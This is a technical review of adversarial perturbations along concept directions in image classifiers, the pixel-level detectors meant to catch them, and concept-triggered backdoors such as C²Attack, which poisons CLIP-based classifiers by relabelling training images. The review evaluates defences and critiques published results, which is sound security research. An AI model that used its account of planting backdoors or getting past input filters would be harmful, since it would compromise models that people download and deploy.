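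There is better evidence that some of these directions matter more than others. The researchers used a different decomposition to extract three components from the latent perturbations, then moved the original activations along one component at a time. Usually, one or two of the three lowered the confidence in the true class and raised it in the target class, though more slowly than the full perturbation did. Components from different attack methods resembled each other when the target was the same. For attacks on one network with "taxi" as the target, similar components appeared whether the original image showed a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. This is roughly what one would expect from the gradient formula, because all attacks with the same target share that class's vector. However, the components have no names, and the study does not establish that any of them corresponds to a property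 a person would recognise.

A small exploratory experiment on CLIP's image encoder did look at named properties. The experimenters used photographs of fruit and vegetables to train linear probes, classifiers that each detect one concept from one layer's activations. They then attacked a picture of a lemon until the model classified it as a tomato. In the last of the encoder's twelve layers, the output of the "ovaloid" probe fell during the attack and that of the "sphere" probe rose. In the first layer and a middle one, the "sphere" probe's output hardly changed. When the target was a banana, which is also yellow, the "yellow" probe's output stayed the same throughout.

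These results fit the idea that a class attack changes the concepts on which the two classes differ but not the ones they share. However, they come from a handful of images, and the experimenters were not confident that their probes measured the intended concepts. A "sphere" probe trained on fruit may partly be a tomato probe, so a rise in its output during an attack towards "tomato" would not be surprising. The grass in the "striped" vector presents the same problem.

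### Attacks on concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models compute concept scores explicitly, so researchers can study concept attacks on them without first estimating a direction. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced attacks that erase or add a concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also describes a "confounding" attack, which removes some concepts and adds others without changing the predicted class.

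Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates how far the concept scores have to move before the class changes. Let s be the vector of concept scores, and let a linear layer with weights w_k and offsets b_k compute the class scores. The shortest move that brings a target class t level with the true class y is

Δs = m (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²,

where m = (w_y − w_t) · s + b_y − b_t is the lead of the true class. This is again a move along the difference between two class vectors. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for making this shortest move longer.

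The abstract reports that SPECTRA increased the required move from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The paper's own results show that these two achievements belong to different models:

| Strength of the SPECTRA term | Accuracy | Required move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |

The largest figure, 4,200, cannot be a real distance in concept space either. The model has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so two score vectors can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest class boundary were 4,200 away from even one image, no possible set of scores would cross it. The model would then give every bird the same label, and it could not reach its 61.6% accuracy on images from 15 species.

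A more basic limitation for input filters is that the calculation changes the concept scores directly, whereas somebody submitting an image can change only the pixels. Sridhar relates the two kinds of change with a bound. If the concept scores change by at most L times the size of a pixel change, then moving them by ‖Δs‖ requires a pixel change of at least ‖Δs‖/L. The bound is weak when L is very large, as it can be in neural networks, and the paper does not measure L. The evidence from pixel attacks consists of two example photographs, on which the attacks changed the undefended model's predictions but not SPECTRA's. The paper therefore covers the geometry of the last layer in some detail but gives little evidence of how easily an attacker can reach it through an image.

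### Superposition

The first-order result explains how small changes add up, but not why a trained network should be sensitive to so many of them at once. One explanation is superposition. Suppose a layer represents an image as h = Σ_j a_j u_j, where a_j is the strength of feature j and u_j is its direction. A layer in superposition holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading off feature j then gives

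u_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (u_i · u_j).

The sum on the right is interference from other features. In ordinary images it stays small because most features are absent. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features that overlap with the concept direction. If 400 features unrelated to stripes each have an overlap of 0.05 with the "striped" direction, increasing each one's activation by 0.02 raises the "striped" reading by 0.4 without adding stripes to the image.

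A three-class example adapted from Stevinson and colleagues shows how the arrangement of the directions determines the attack. A linear model receives one number per class as evidence and stores all three in two dimensions, with horse at (1, 0), zebra at (0, 1) and donkey at (0.71, −0.71). The most efficient attack from horse to zebra pushes along (−1, 1). Its dot products with the class directions are −1 for horse, +1 for zebra and −1.41 for donkey. The attack therefore removes more donkey evidence than horse evidence, although donkey evidence should not affect the choice between a horse and a zebra. If the donkey direction were (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with the attack would be zero and the donkey evidence would not change.

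Stevinson and colleagues tested this account on small networks that had to identify which class had the most evidence after squeezing all of it through a narrow layer. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the ones that the geometry predicts, compared with zero for random directions. When the layer had one dimension per class, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

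| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The account also explains why an attack on one model often works on another. Between different networks, 98% of attacks transferred when the structure of the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

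The evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer of varying width before the class scores. They compared each attack's predicted side effects on uninvolved classes with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, so interference explains the form of the attacks well when the layer is very narrow. But accuracy under attack was between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width. Widening the layer to reduce interference did not make the models any safer, perhaps because interference remained in earlier layers or because something else made them vulnerable.

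In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data caused the networks to represent more of them, and vulnerability to attack rose accordingly, apart from one dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Conversely, adding attacked inputs to the training data (adversarial training) reduced the number of features per dimension.

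Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. The reconstruction should be more accurate if the features overlap less. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training might also make activations easier to reconstruct by simplifying them in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on small networks.

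### Non-robust features

The main rival account, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can change, such as a texture too faint for people to notice. On this view, the pattern is a valid cue because it does occur more often in pictures of zebras, and the attacker adds it to a picture of a horse. In a well-known experiment that supports this account, researchers perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new model on them. The new model then classified ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

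Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition can also explain this result, because an attack activates a mixture of interfering features that are each useful on their own. Stevinson and colleagues see the explanations as complementary and claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. In their account, the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how much its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

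If attacks work through interference, they should activate features in combinations that natural images hardly ever produce, and a response check could look for those combinations. If attacks instead add real but invisible evidence for the target class, the resulting features might resemble those of clean images from that class, which would make the attacks harder to detect.

In a preliminary test on CLIP, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations of successfully attacked images with an SAE's reconstruction of them. In three of the four layers they tried, this restored the correct answer for only 1% or 2% of the images, so most of the attack's effect passes through directions that the SAE learned from ordinary images. In the last layer, it restored the correct answer for 11% of attacked images but also made the answers wrong for 14% of clean images.

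The number of active features somewhat supports the interference account. In the last stage of ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active SAE features for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. But the average was 128 for the single-step attack, so a filter relying on this count would miss that simpler attack almost entirely.

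## The case for checking the pixels

An attacker who can only submit images can shift the model's features only by changing pixels. A filter that detects those changes can work without information about which direction the attacker chose or how the model represents the concept. It also doesn't use estimated concept vectors, so errors in them don't affect it. This argument does not apply to concept triggers.

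The other half of the argument is that optimised noise need not resemble anything in a photograph. The first-order attack follows the signs of a gradient, which need not match the surfaces and edges in the picture. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, by contrast, usually show the same surface and have similar values. Take six neighbouring pixels from a clear sky, on the brightness scale of 0 to 255:

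| | Values | Differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 120, 121, 121, 122, 123, 123 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| After an attack with ε = 4/255 | 124, 117, 117, 126, 119, 127 | −7, 0, 9, −7, 8 |

A person would hardly notice pixel values changing by four steps, but the resulting differences between neighbouring pixels are unusual for a sky. They would not stand out in fur or gravel, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by 20 or 30 steps. A filter therefore has to combine weak evidence from the whole image.

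An attack must change the pixels, but a filter may still be unable to recognise the change. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear boundary can separate an attacked image from its original if the attack moves the image's statistics by more than clean images vary. The proof assumes this shift, which is the hard part to establish, and uses both images to construct the boundary. A filter never receives the original and needs one boundary that works for all images. The case for pixel checks therefore depends on experiments.

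### Conspicuous patches

Some attackers place a printed sticker or a garish square in the scene and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Patch detectors rely on that region differing sharply from its surroundings. *PatchBlock* (2026) looks for regions that are statistical outliers and simplifies their content to weaken the attack. *AutoDetect* (2025) trains an autoencoder on ordinary images, divides each new image into equal areas and averages the reconstruction error in each. It then compares the largest average with the range for clean images.

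Attacks that use conspicuous patches or accessories can be easy to detect. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a detector that receives only the image, and it reached an AUC of 99.99% on photographs of faces with adversarial stickers, glasses or masks. *SpaNN* (2025) reports an accuracy of at least 96.64% in image classification for any number of patches, although it relies on saliency and so may not be a pure pixel check. Detection can fail when the patch is inconspicuous, as with the low-visibility patches of *IAP* (2025), which got past all six patch defences in its tests.

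These results provide little evidence about direction perturbations with a small ε, which change the whole image slightly and leave no distinct region for a filter to locate. They would apply if an attacker computed a patch, rather than faint noise, to move the features along a concept direction.

### Noise residuals

Steganography hides messages in images through tiny pixel changes, and steganalysis is the art of detecting them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied two of its methods to adversarial perturbations. The simpler one, SPAM, works as follows:

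1. Subtract each pixel value from its neighbour's, separately in eight directions.
2. Keep only differences from −3 to 3.
3. For each run of three successive differences, estimate how probable the third is given the first two.
4. Average these probabilities over the horizontal and vertical directions, and separately over the diagonals. This gives 2 × 7³ = 686 numbers.
5. Train a classifier to separate the numbers of clean images from those of attacked ones.

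In the sky example, all five differences fall within the range from −3 to 3 before the attack, but only one does afterwards. The larger method, SRM, uses 45 rules to predict each pixel from its neighbours. It keeps the prediction errors, or residuals, and counts how often each combination of neighbouring residuals occurs, which produces 34,671 numbers. Both methods suppress the picture's content to make weak noise easier to measure.

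In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) report the most useful test for an operator, because it fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. They trained several detectors on 15,651 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair an original and a version attacked with FGSM, and tested them on other attacks too. Each attack searched for a small perturbation just large enough to fool EfficientNet-b0, a convolutional classifier, rather than using a fixed ε. The best detector was SRNet, a neural network built for steganalysis.

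| Attack | Average length of the perturbation | Caught by SRM | Caught by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72.0% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 84 | 65.0% | 93.3% |
| Carlini & Wagner (C&W) | 97 | 68.8% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 79.5% | 94.8% |

The lengths are Euclidean distances on the brightness scale. Changing about 7,000 of the image's 150,528 values (under 5%) by a single step each gives a length of 84. SRNet still caught 93% of the PGD images. The attackers in this test did not try to evade the detector, and detection fell steeply when Bonnet and colleagues tried to.

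An attacker cannot make a perturbation arbitrarily small, because an ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps and the altered image has to be rounded to fit. On very vulnerable networks, the perturbation is so weak that this rounding can undo the attack.

### Frequency spectra

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to patterns that alternate at every pixel, and gives each wave's strength, called its magnitude. Spectral tests assume that a perturbation changes these magnitudes in a similar way across many images, even though the perturbation looks random in the pixels.

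In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. They attacked a VGG-16 network, computed the magnitudes for about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, and trained a separate linear classifier for each attack. The classifier for PGD with an ε of 0.03 had an AUC of 97.9%. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught 93% of attacked images and flagged about 6% of clean ones.

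The method nearly failed against attacks that minimise their perturbation. Its AUC was 60.9% for DeepFool, which stops as soon as the predicted class changes, and 56.1% for C&W, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. For C&W, it caught 51% of attacked images but also flagged about 42% of clean ones.

SRNet caught 94.5% of C&W images, so a pixel check can sometimes detect a small perturbation. Image size may partly explain the difference, since the ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many values and therefore offer more evidence. But size cannot be the whole explanation. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) combined Fourier features with the image's entropy and reached only 50% accuracy for DeepFool and C&W on ImageNet. SRNet's design probably matters too, because it preserves faint high-frequency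 signals that most image networks average away.

Newer pixel checks combine several kinds of evidence. Yang and colleagues reduce each image to 51 numbers, most of which describe its frequencies and the strength and direction of its edges, and train small classifiers on them. They also tested the method on visual jailbreaks, which are images optimised to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Accuracy fell with the budget:

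| Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 98.2% |
| 64/255 | 94.8% |
| 32/255 | 92.4% |
| 16/255 | 86.8% |

Each test set had about 200 images, half of them attacked. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate for these tests, but because the two groups were equal in size, an accuracy of 86.8% means the false-alarm and missed-attack rates average about 13%. Even the smallest of these budgets is well above the 8 to 10 steps that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used.

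Wang and colleagues obtained better results at a smaller perturbation budget. They measured the mean and covariance of FGSM noise, then altered both at random for every batch of training images. They drew artificial noise from each altered distribution and added it to half of the images, mostly around fine detail. This trained the detector to recognise a broad family of noises rather than one attack. On a subset of ImageNet with an ε of 4/255, its AUC was between 98.6% and 99.4% for eight attacks not used in training. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, although a poor one is unlikely with an AUC this high.

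The detector's performance depended heavily on where its training noise was placed. Some attackers use generative models to make perturbations that are strong around salient objects and fine detail but weak in smooth backgrounds such as sky, where they would be easier to detect. The detector's AUC for five such attacks was 92% to 99%. When Wang and colleagues omitted the step that concentrates the training noise around edges, the AUC dropped to between 52% and 72% for four of the five. A rival detector, EPSAD, had an AUC of 99.9% for ordinary PGD but 15% for a version in which a diffusion model shapes the perturbation. An AUC that far below 50% means EPSAD usually rated attacked images as cleaner than clean ones.

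An attacker could also warp the image very slightly instead of adding noise. Neighbouring pixels would still come from the same surfaces, so the differences between them would stay close to those in a photograph. A limit on changes to pixel values does not describe such a warp well, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change a few values greatly. Neither Bonnet and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack, so their detection rates should not be assumed to apply to it.

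The frequency assumption has indirect support for CLIP. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that blurring barely changes CLIP's embeddings of clean images but shifts those of attacked images considerably. This is a response check because it compares embeddings, but the result suggests that perturbations against CLIP also depend on medium and high frequencies, where a pixel check can look for them.

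### Compression, resizing and enhancement

Most images on the internet have gone through JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression could reverse small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reported that compression easily removes DeepFool's minimal perturbations. If compression removes both the attack and the signs of it that a filter would detect, the filter's miss does no harm. The difficult case is a perturbation that still works after compression but no longer has the statistics that the filter learned to recognise.

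Ordinary processing can also resemble an attack. Super-resolution software, which enlarges an image and fills in plausible detail, changes the high frequencies by design. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) studies malicious versions of such software, whose output looks normal but makes a classifier mistake war planes for trailer trucks. This attack is in the software's weights and has no perturbation budget, but the paper's detector must still distinguish malicious fine detail from harmless fine detail. It summarises each image by its power in 256 frequency bands.

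When the training and test images came from the same type of super-resolution network, the detector's AUC was between 92.6% and 99.7%. Reid and colleagues then trained it on two types and tested it on the third. When the third was SRCNN, the detector classified every attacked image as clean. The attacks in the other two networks had increased the power at the highest frequencies, while the SRCNN attack mostly reduced it. When the detector was trained on all three types, its AUC for SRCNN was 93.4%. Extra high-frequency power is evidently not a universal sign of tampering, so an operator would need training images that cover both the attacks and the ordinary processing the filter will encounter.

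### Low-variance components

Principal component analysis can also be applied to the pixels themselves. The filter's developer computes the directions u_j in which clean images vary, from the strongest to the weakest, and the standard deviation σ_j along each. For a new image x and the average clean image x̄, the filter calculates

z_j = u_j · (x − x̄) / σ_j.

The test relies on photographs having almost no content in the last components, while perturbations spread into all of them. If each pixel value rises or falls by ε at random, the typical shift along any u_j is ε. When ε is 4/255 (0.0157), this shift changes z_j by 0.003 where σ_j is 5, but by about 8 where σ_j is 0.002.

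*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) used only the variance of the late coefficients, from the 2,500th of 3,072 onward on CIFAR-10, and reported a clear separation between attacked and clean images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reproduced the difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but found that the last 74 components hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, presumably because some pixels at the margins are black in every picture, which makes any change to them conspicuous. Photographs rarely have such pixels. Liu and colleagues write that the test is effective only on MNIST, and an attacker who knows about it can avoid the late components.

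The full covariance matrix is also hard to compute for larger images, with nearly 23 billion entries at 224 by 224 pixels. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) avoids this by treating the 224 rows of an image as separate observations. This makes the calculation easy, but the result describes how the rows of one picture vary rather than how photographs differ from each other. This check has the weakest evidence for photographs of all the pixel checks.

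### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. If its training images were all clean, it should reproduce natural content well and unnatural noise badly. The filter flags an image when the average squared difference between the input and the reconstruction is too large.

Checking an autoencoder's reconstruction error works better for patches than for faint noise. Suppose the autoencoder's typical error on clean images is 0.05 per pixel value, which gives an average squared error of 0.0025. If it removes a perturbation of 4/255 completely, the squared error rises by only 0.00025, or 10%. The error could easily differ by more than that between clean images of a plain wall and a leafy tree. A patch, however, can produce a very large error in one small area, which is why *AutoDetect* examines areas separately.

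Wang and colleagues compared their detector with DIRE, a related detector that uses a diffusion model for the reconstruction. DIRE's AUC was 90% to 91% for the five attacks made with generative models. This is better than expected from the simple calculation, but below their own detector's result for each of these attacks.

Reconstruction error can also respond to small changes in ways that the calculation does not account for. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) computed imperceptible perturbations that increase the error. The detectors they attacked treat a low error as a sign that an image is AI-generated, so raising it made generated images pass as real. To evade a filter for perturbations, an attacker would have to keep the error low, which their attack does not attempt.

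### Whether aiming at a concept changes the pixel pattern

One-step attacks aimed at "striped" and at "zebra" with the same ε differ only in which pixel values they raise and which they lower. Tests of residuals and frequencies depend on that pattern, so the target could affect their results.

A perturbation towards a concept with a smooth gradient would be harder to detect from residuals than one towards a concept that depends on fine texture. Suppose the best way to make an image more "yellow" were to raise all its red and green values by four steps and lower all its blue values by four. The sky pixels would become 124, 125, 125, 126, 127, 127 in a raised channel, and each would drop by four in the blue channel. The differences between neighbours within each channel would stay the same, so SPAM would detect nothing. This is an extreme case, because real gradients tend to be much more irregular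 than a pure tint.

One refinement of residual tests does depend on the attacker's target. Liu and colleagues give more weight to the pixels an attacker is likely to change, which they estimate from the model's gradients for several randomly chosen classes. An attack along a concept direction might change other pixels. The defender could recalculate the weights for a particular concept, but would have to guess which one, and the filter would no longer be independent of the model.

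In the earlier horse and zebra example, the stripes direction required a larger ε than the direct route between the classes, so an attacker who insists on using the stripes concept would leave a stronger trace in the pixels.

None of these studies tests the same detector on both a class attack and a perturbation aimed at a named concept. The jailbreak test by Yang and colleagues comes closest, because its images target generated text rather than a class label. But it is hard to interpret as evidence of transfer, because they mention both a training split of the jailbreak images and a "pre-trained" detector. A simple direct comparison would be to attack the same photographs with the same optimiser, once along a concept vector and once along the difference between two class vectors, and compare detection rates at 5% false alarms. The comparison should be run at equal pixel budgets and at equal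 movements in feature space, and should cover both colours and textures.

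## The case that concept attacks pass input checks

Every pixel check looks for changes made to the image. An attacker who can make the model react to the scene itself doesn't need to change the image, so some argue that concept attacks leave nothing for an input check to find. The main evidence is C²Attack, a backdoor that makes a classifier call a duck on conspicuous water a "boat". Hu and colleagues write that it can bypass defences "designed to detect external perturbations", which is a narrower claim than the one people often cite the attack to support.

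### How C²Attack builds its trigger

The idea came from a study of BadNets, an older backdoor whose trigger is a small patch of black or white pixels. Hu and colleagues trained one clean classifier and one with the BadNets backdoor, both built on CLIP. They used text-based decomposition to list the five concepts that best described each of four attention heads. Adding the patch to the images barely changed the clean classifier's lists, but it almost completely changed the lists for three of the four heads in the backdoored classifier. They concluded that a patch works by shifting the concepts inside the model, and that an attacker could use a concept as the trigger directly.

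C²Attack relabels the training images that score highest for the trigger concept. In the main experiments, the score of an image x is f(x) · c / ‖c‖², where f(x) is CLIP's image embedding and c is a concept vector from a linear SVM fitted to 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. The attacker sets a threshold σ that 1% of the training images exceed, which selects 500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. After relabelling them, the attacker trains the classification layer and the last nine layers of CLIP's image encoder. One pass through the data is enough for CIFAR-10.

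After that, any unaltered photograph that scores above σ should produce the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% for all ten concepts in the main results, and clean accuracy was between 96.4% and 97.8%, compared with 98.1% without the backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, the success rate was between 90.0% and 93.6%. Two other ways of scoring the concepts worked about as well as the SVM on CIFAR-10.

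### Three defences that process the input

Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor against five defences, of which ShrinkPad, Auto-Encoder and SCALE-UP process the incoming image.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) describes ShrinkPad, which shrinks an image by a few pixels and places it at a random position in a black frame of the original size. With a margin of four pixels, a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image becomes 28 by 28 and can land in any of 25 positions. A model that has learned to react to a patch in one exact corner may no longer react to it. But an airplane is still recognisable when it is an eighth smaller, so there is little reason to expect ShrinkPad to remove a concept.

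*Neural Trojans* (2017) introduced Auto-Encoder, a defense that passes every image through an autoencoder before classification, which should remove an unusual trigger. In the paper's experiment, which used 60,000 legitimate training samples, a backdoored classifier with this defense gave the same output as a clean classifier for 96.8% of the attacker's inputs. But a natural photograph of water belongs to the distribution that the autoencoder learned, so the autoencoder should preserve the water.

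SCALE-UP instead multiplies all pixel values by increasing factors, caps them at the maximum, and sends each brightened copy to the classifier. The score is the share of copies that keep the original image's predicted class, and a high score is suspicious. *SCALE-UP* (2023) reports that predictions for images with a trigger are significantly more consistent than those for clean images. The BadNets patch illustrates one possible reason. Its black pixels are 0 and its white pixels are already at the maximum, so multiplication leaves the patch unchanged while the rest of the picture washes out. If a picture with a patch keeps its predicted class in all five brightened copies and a clean one does so in two, their scores are 1.0 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Multiplication does change the pixel values of water, so it washes out along with the duck.

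ShrinkPad and Auto-Encoder clean images, and only SCALE-UP flags suspicious ones. SCALE-UP is a response check because it uses the model's predictions. An operator could turn either cleaning method into a response check by comparing the predictions before and after cleaning, but Hu and colleagues report no such comparison. They also did not run a pixel check that flags suspicious images, such as a test of noise residuals or frequencies.

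Their results include two other backdoors that are useful for comparison. SSBA adds faint noise computed separately for each image, and Refool adds what looks like a reflection in a window. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Defence | BadNets | SSBA | Refool | C²Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 100 |
| | ShrinkPad | 1.6 | 97.5 | 94.2 | 100 |
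| | Auto-Encoder | 2.1 | 0.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| | SCALE-UP | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0 | 92.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None | 96.2 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| | ShrinkPad | 0.4 | 92.4 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| | Auto-Encoder | 2.7 | 1.5 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| | SCALE-UP | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 83.0 |

C²Attack is the only attack in the table that all three defences failed to stop. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, each defence reduced its success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Clean accuracy also fell by 2 to 7 points, so some of this reduction probably came from general damage to the images or from SCALE-UP rejecting clean images.

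Attacks that do not use concepts can also survive ShrinkPad. SSBA and Refool, which change the pixels, both survived it on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet they survived it slightly better than C²Attack did. WaNet, a backdoor that warps the image a little, kept a success rate of 86.5% on CIFAR-10. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) also reports that ShrinkPad's results vary substantially between attacks and datasets, and that it works well when resizing disrupts the trigger. A high success rate after ShrinkPad therefore means that the trigger tolerates a small change of size and position, not that the pixels contain no evidence of it.

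Refool survived Auto-Encoder, but this result is harder to interpret. Rebuilding the images reduced clean accuracy by 10.5 points for the classifier with the BadNets backdoor but by only 0.7 points for the one with the Refool backdoor. The same autoencoder should damage the same clean images about equally, so the two tests may have used reconstructions of different quality.

For SCALE-UP, which produced the most relevant result, Hu and colleagues report the attack success rate and clean accuracy but no detection rate or false-alarm rate. If they counted a flagged image as neither a successful attack nor a correct classification, we can calculate the missing rates from the drops in the other two. For BadNets, SCALE-UP would have caught about 99% of the attacked images and flagged about 3% of the clean images that the model classified correctly. For C²Attack on CIFAR-10, it would have caught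 about 8% and flagged between 4% and 5%, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

Their appendix also describes SCALE-UP backwards, as a method that resizes images and treats inconsistent predictions as suspicious. A method using that rule should have missed BadNets, but SCALE-UP stopped it almost completely, so the error is probably only in the description.

SCALE-UP can miss pixel triggers too. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) presents a backdoor that adds a faint trigger to pictures of traffic signs. In a test of 20 images, the SCALE-UP scores were about the same with and without the trigger. This is a small sample, but it shows that a low score doesn't prove the pixels are untouched.

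### Defences that act on the model

The remaining tests by Hu and colleagues do not concern input filters, although people often quote their results alongside those above. Fine-tuning, which retrains the suspect model on a small clean dataset, left C²Attack with a 94.0% success rate on CIFAR-10. ABL (anti-backdoor learning) works during training by finding examples that the model learns suspiciously well and then making the model unlearn them. C²Attack still succeeded 100% of the time after ABL.

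DECREE and SSL-Cleanse test an image encoder for backdoors by searching for a small patch of pixels that would reproduce a trigger's effect. Of ten encoders with a C²Attack backdoor, DECREE detected none and SSL-Cleanse detected one, whose trigger concept was "mirror". This is a serious gap for anyone who downloads an encoder from a stranger. But neither method checks the images that users submit, so these results don't show whether an input filter would work.

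### Airplanes that the model calls airplanes

In the CIFAR-10 tests of the defences, "airplane" was apparently both the trigger concept and the target class. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 airplanes, so if the concept extractor works as intended, most of the 500 highest-scoring images are airplanes, and labelling them "airplane" leaves their labels unchanged. If the test images are airplanes too, a success rate of 100% shows only that the classifier recognises airplanes, which it is expected to do even after ShrinkPad.

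Researchers usually prevent this by leaving images of the target class out of the test. The example code for ShrinkPad in *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, uses a measure called "ASR_NoTarget", whose name suggests this exclusion. Hu and colleagues do not mention excluding these images, and their formula for selecting images has no condition on the original label.

The results for the other attacks suggest that their tests excluded images from the target class. BadNets had a success rate of 0.0% after fine-tuning. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so even a fully repaired model would assign about 10% of a complete test set to the target. If the C²Attack test also excluded the target class, its images would be things like birds and ships that happen to score high for "airplane", and the result would be meaningful.

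Two other results in the paper give conflicting evidence about whether the test images were airplanes. C²Attack still succeeded in 100% of cases when the attacker relabelled only 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, as would be expected if the test images were airplanes and the relabelling had no effect. But a physical backdoor, which uses real objects as triggers, reached only 58.2% with the same concept. If both attacks used the same test images, most of those images can't have been airplanes, because the classifier's clean accuracy was 97.3%. This comparison is inconclusive because the paper does not explain how a physical trigger would work in CIFAR-10 pictures. Running an untouched classifier on the same test images and reporting how often it labels them "airplane" would settle the question.

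The Tiny-ImageNet results are safer evidence for this reason. Their undefended success rate and clean accuracy match the paper's figures for the concept "horse", and those on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, match its figures for "back". On CIFAR-100, C²Attack kept a success rate of 94.3% after ShrinkPad, 93.9% after Auto-Encoder and 92.6% after SCALE-UP. The attack therefore seems to withstand these defenses even if one discards the CIFAR-10 figures.

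The attack succeeded in every case with "oven", "cushion" and "air conditioner" as trigger concepts, although CIFAR-10 consists of vehicles and animals. The 500 training images that score highest for "oven" can hardly contain many ovens. They are the images that lie furthest along the vector that the SVM found, much as pinstripes ranked highest for the "CEO" vector. The trigger is a region of feature space that need not correspond to anything a person would call an oven, which weakens the claim that the backdoor uses human-understandable concepts. This doesn't affect whether a pixel check can detect the attack, because the images are unaltered either way.

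### Why the result does not extend to small perturbations

No pixel check can recognise a concept trigger, and this follows from the definition without any experiment. Let C be the set of natural photographs that score above σ. The attacker's image is a photograph from C, and so are the harmless photographs of the same concept that other users submit. A pixel check uses only the image, so if the attacker simply picks a typical photograph,

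P(flag | attacker's photograph from C) = P(flag | harmless photograph from C).

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate on such photographs are therefore equal, and an AUC comparing the two groups is exactly 50%. The same is true of a check that uses only features from a separate, clean model, because those features also depend only on the image.

An operator who knew the trigger could still refuse every photograph in C. If 1% of users' images score above σ, this would block only 1% of harmless traffic. But in practice the operator would have to guess the concept. Hu and colleagues made the attack work with 30 different concepts, and refusing the top 1% of images for each could block up to 30% of harmless traffic.

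This limit does not apply to checks that use the backdoored model's own answers, because those answers depend on how the attacker trained the model as well as on the image. SCALE-UP is one such check, so its failure was not inevitable. Another is to compare the backdoored model's answer with a clean classifier's. The clean classifier would label the duck correctly, and the disagreement with "boat" would be a reason to look more closely.

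None of this applies to a direction perturbation, because the altered image x + δ is not a photograph from the camera's distribution. The detection rate can therefore differ from the false-alarm rate, as it did in the steganalysis tests by Bonnet and colleagues. The attackers in those tests did not try to evade the detector, but neither did anybody in the C²Attack experiments.

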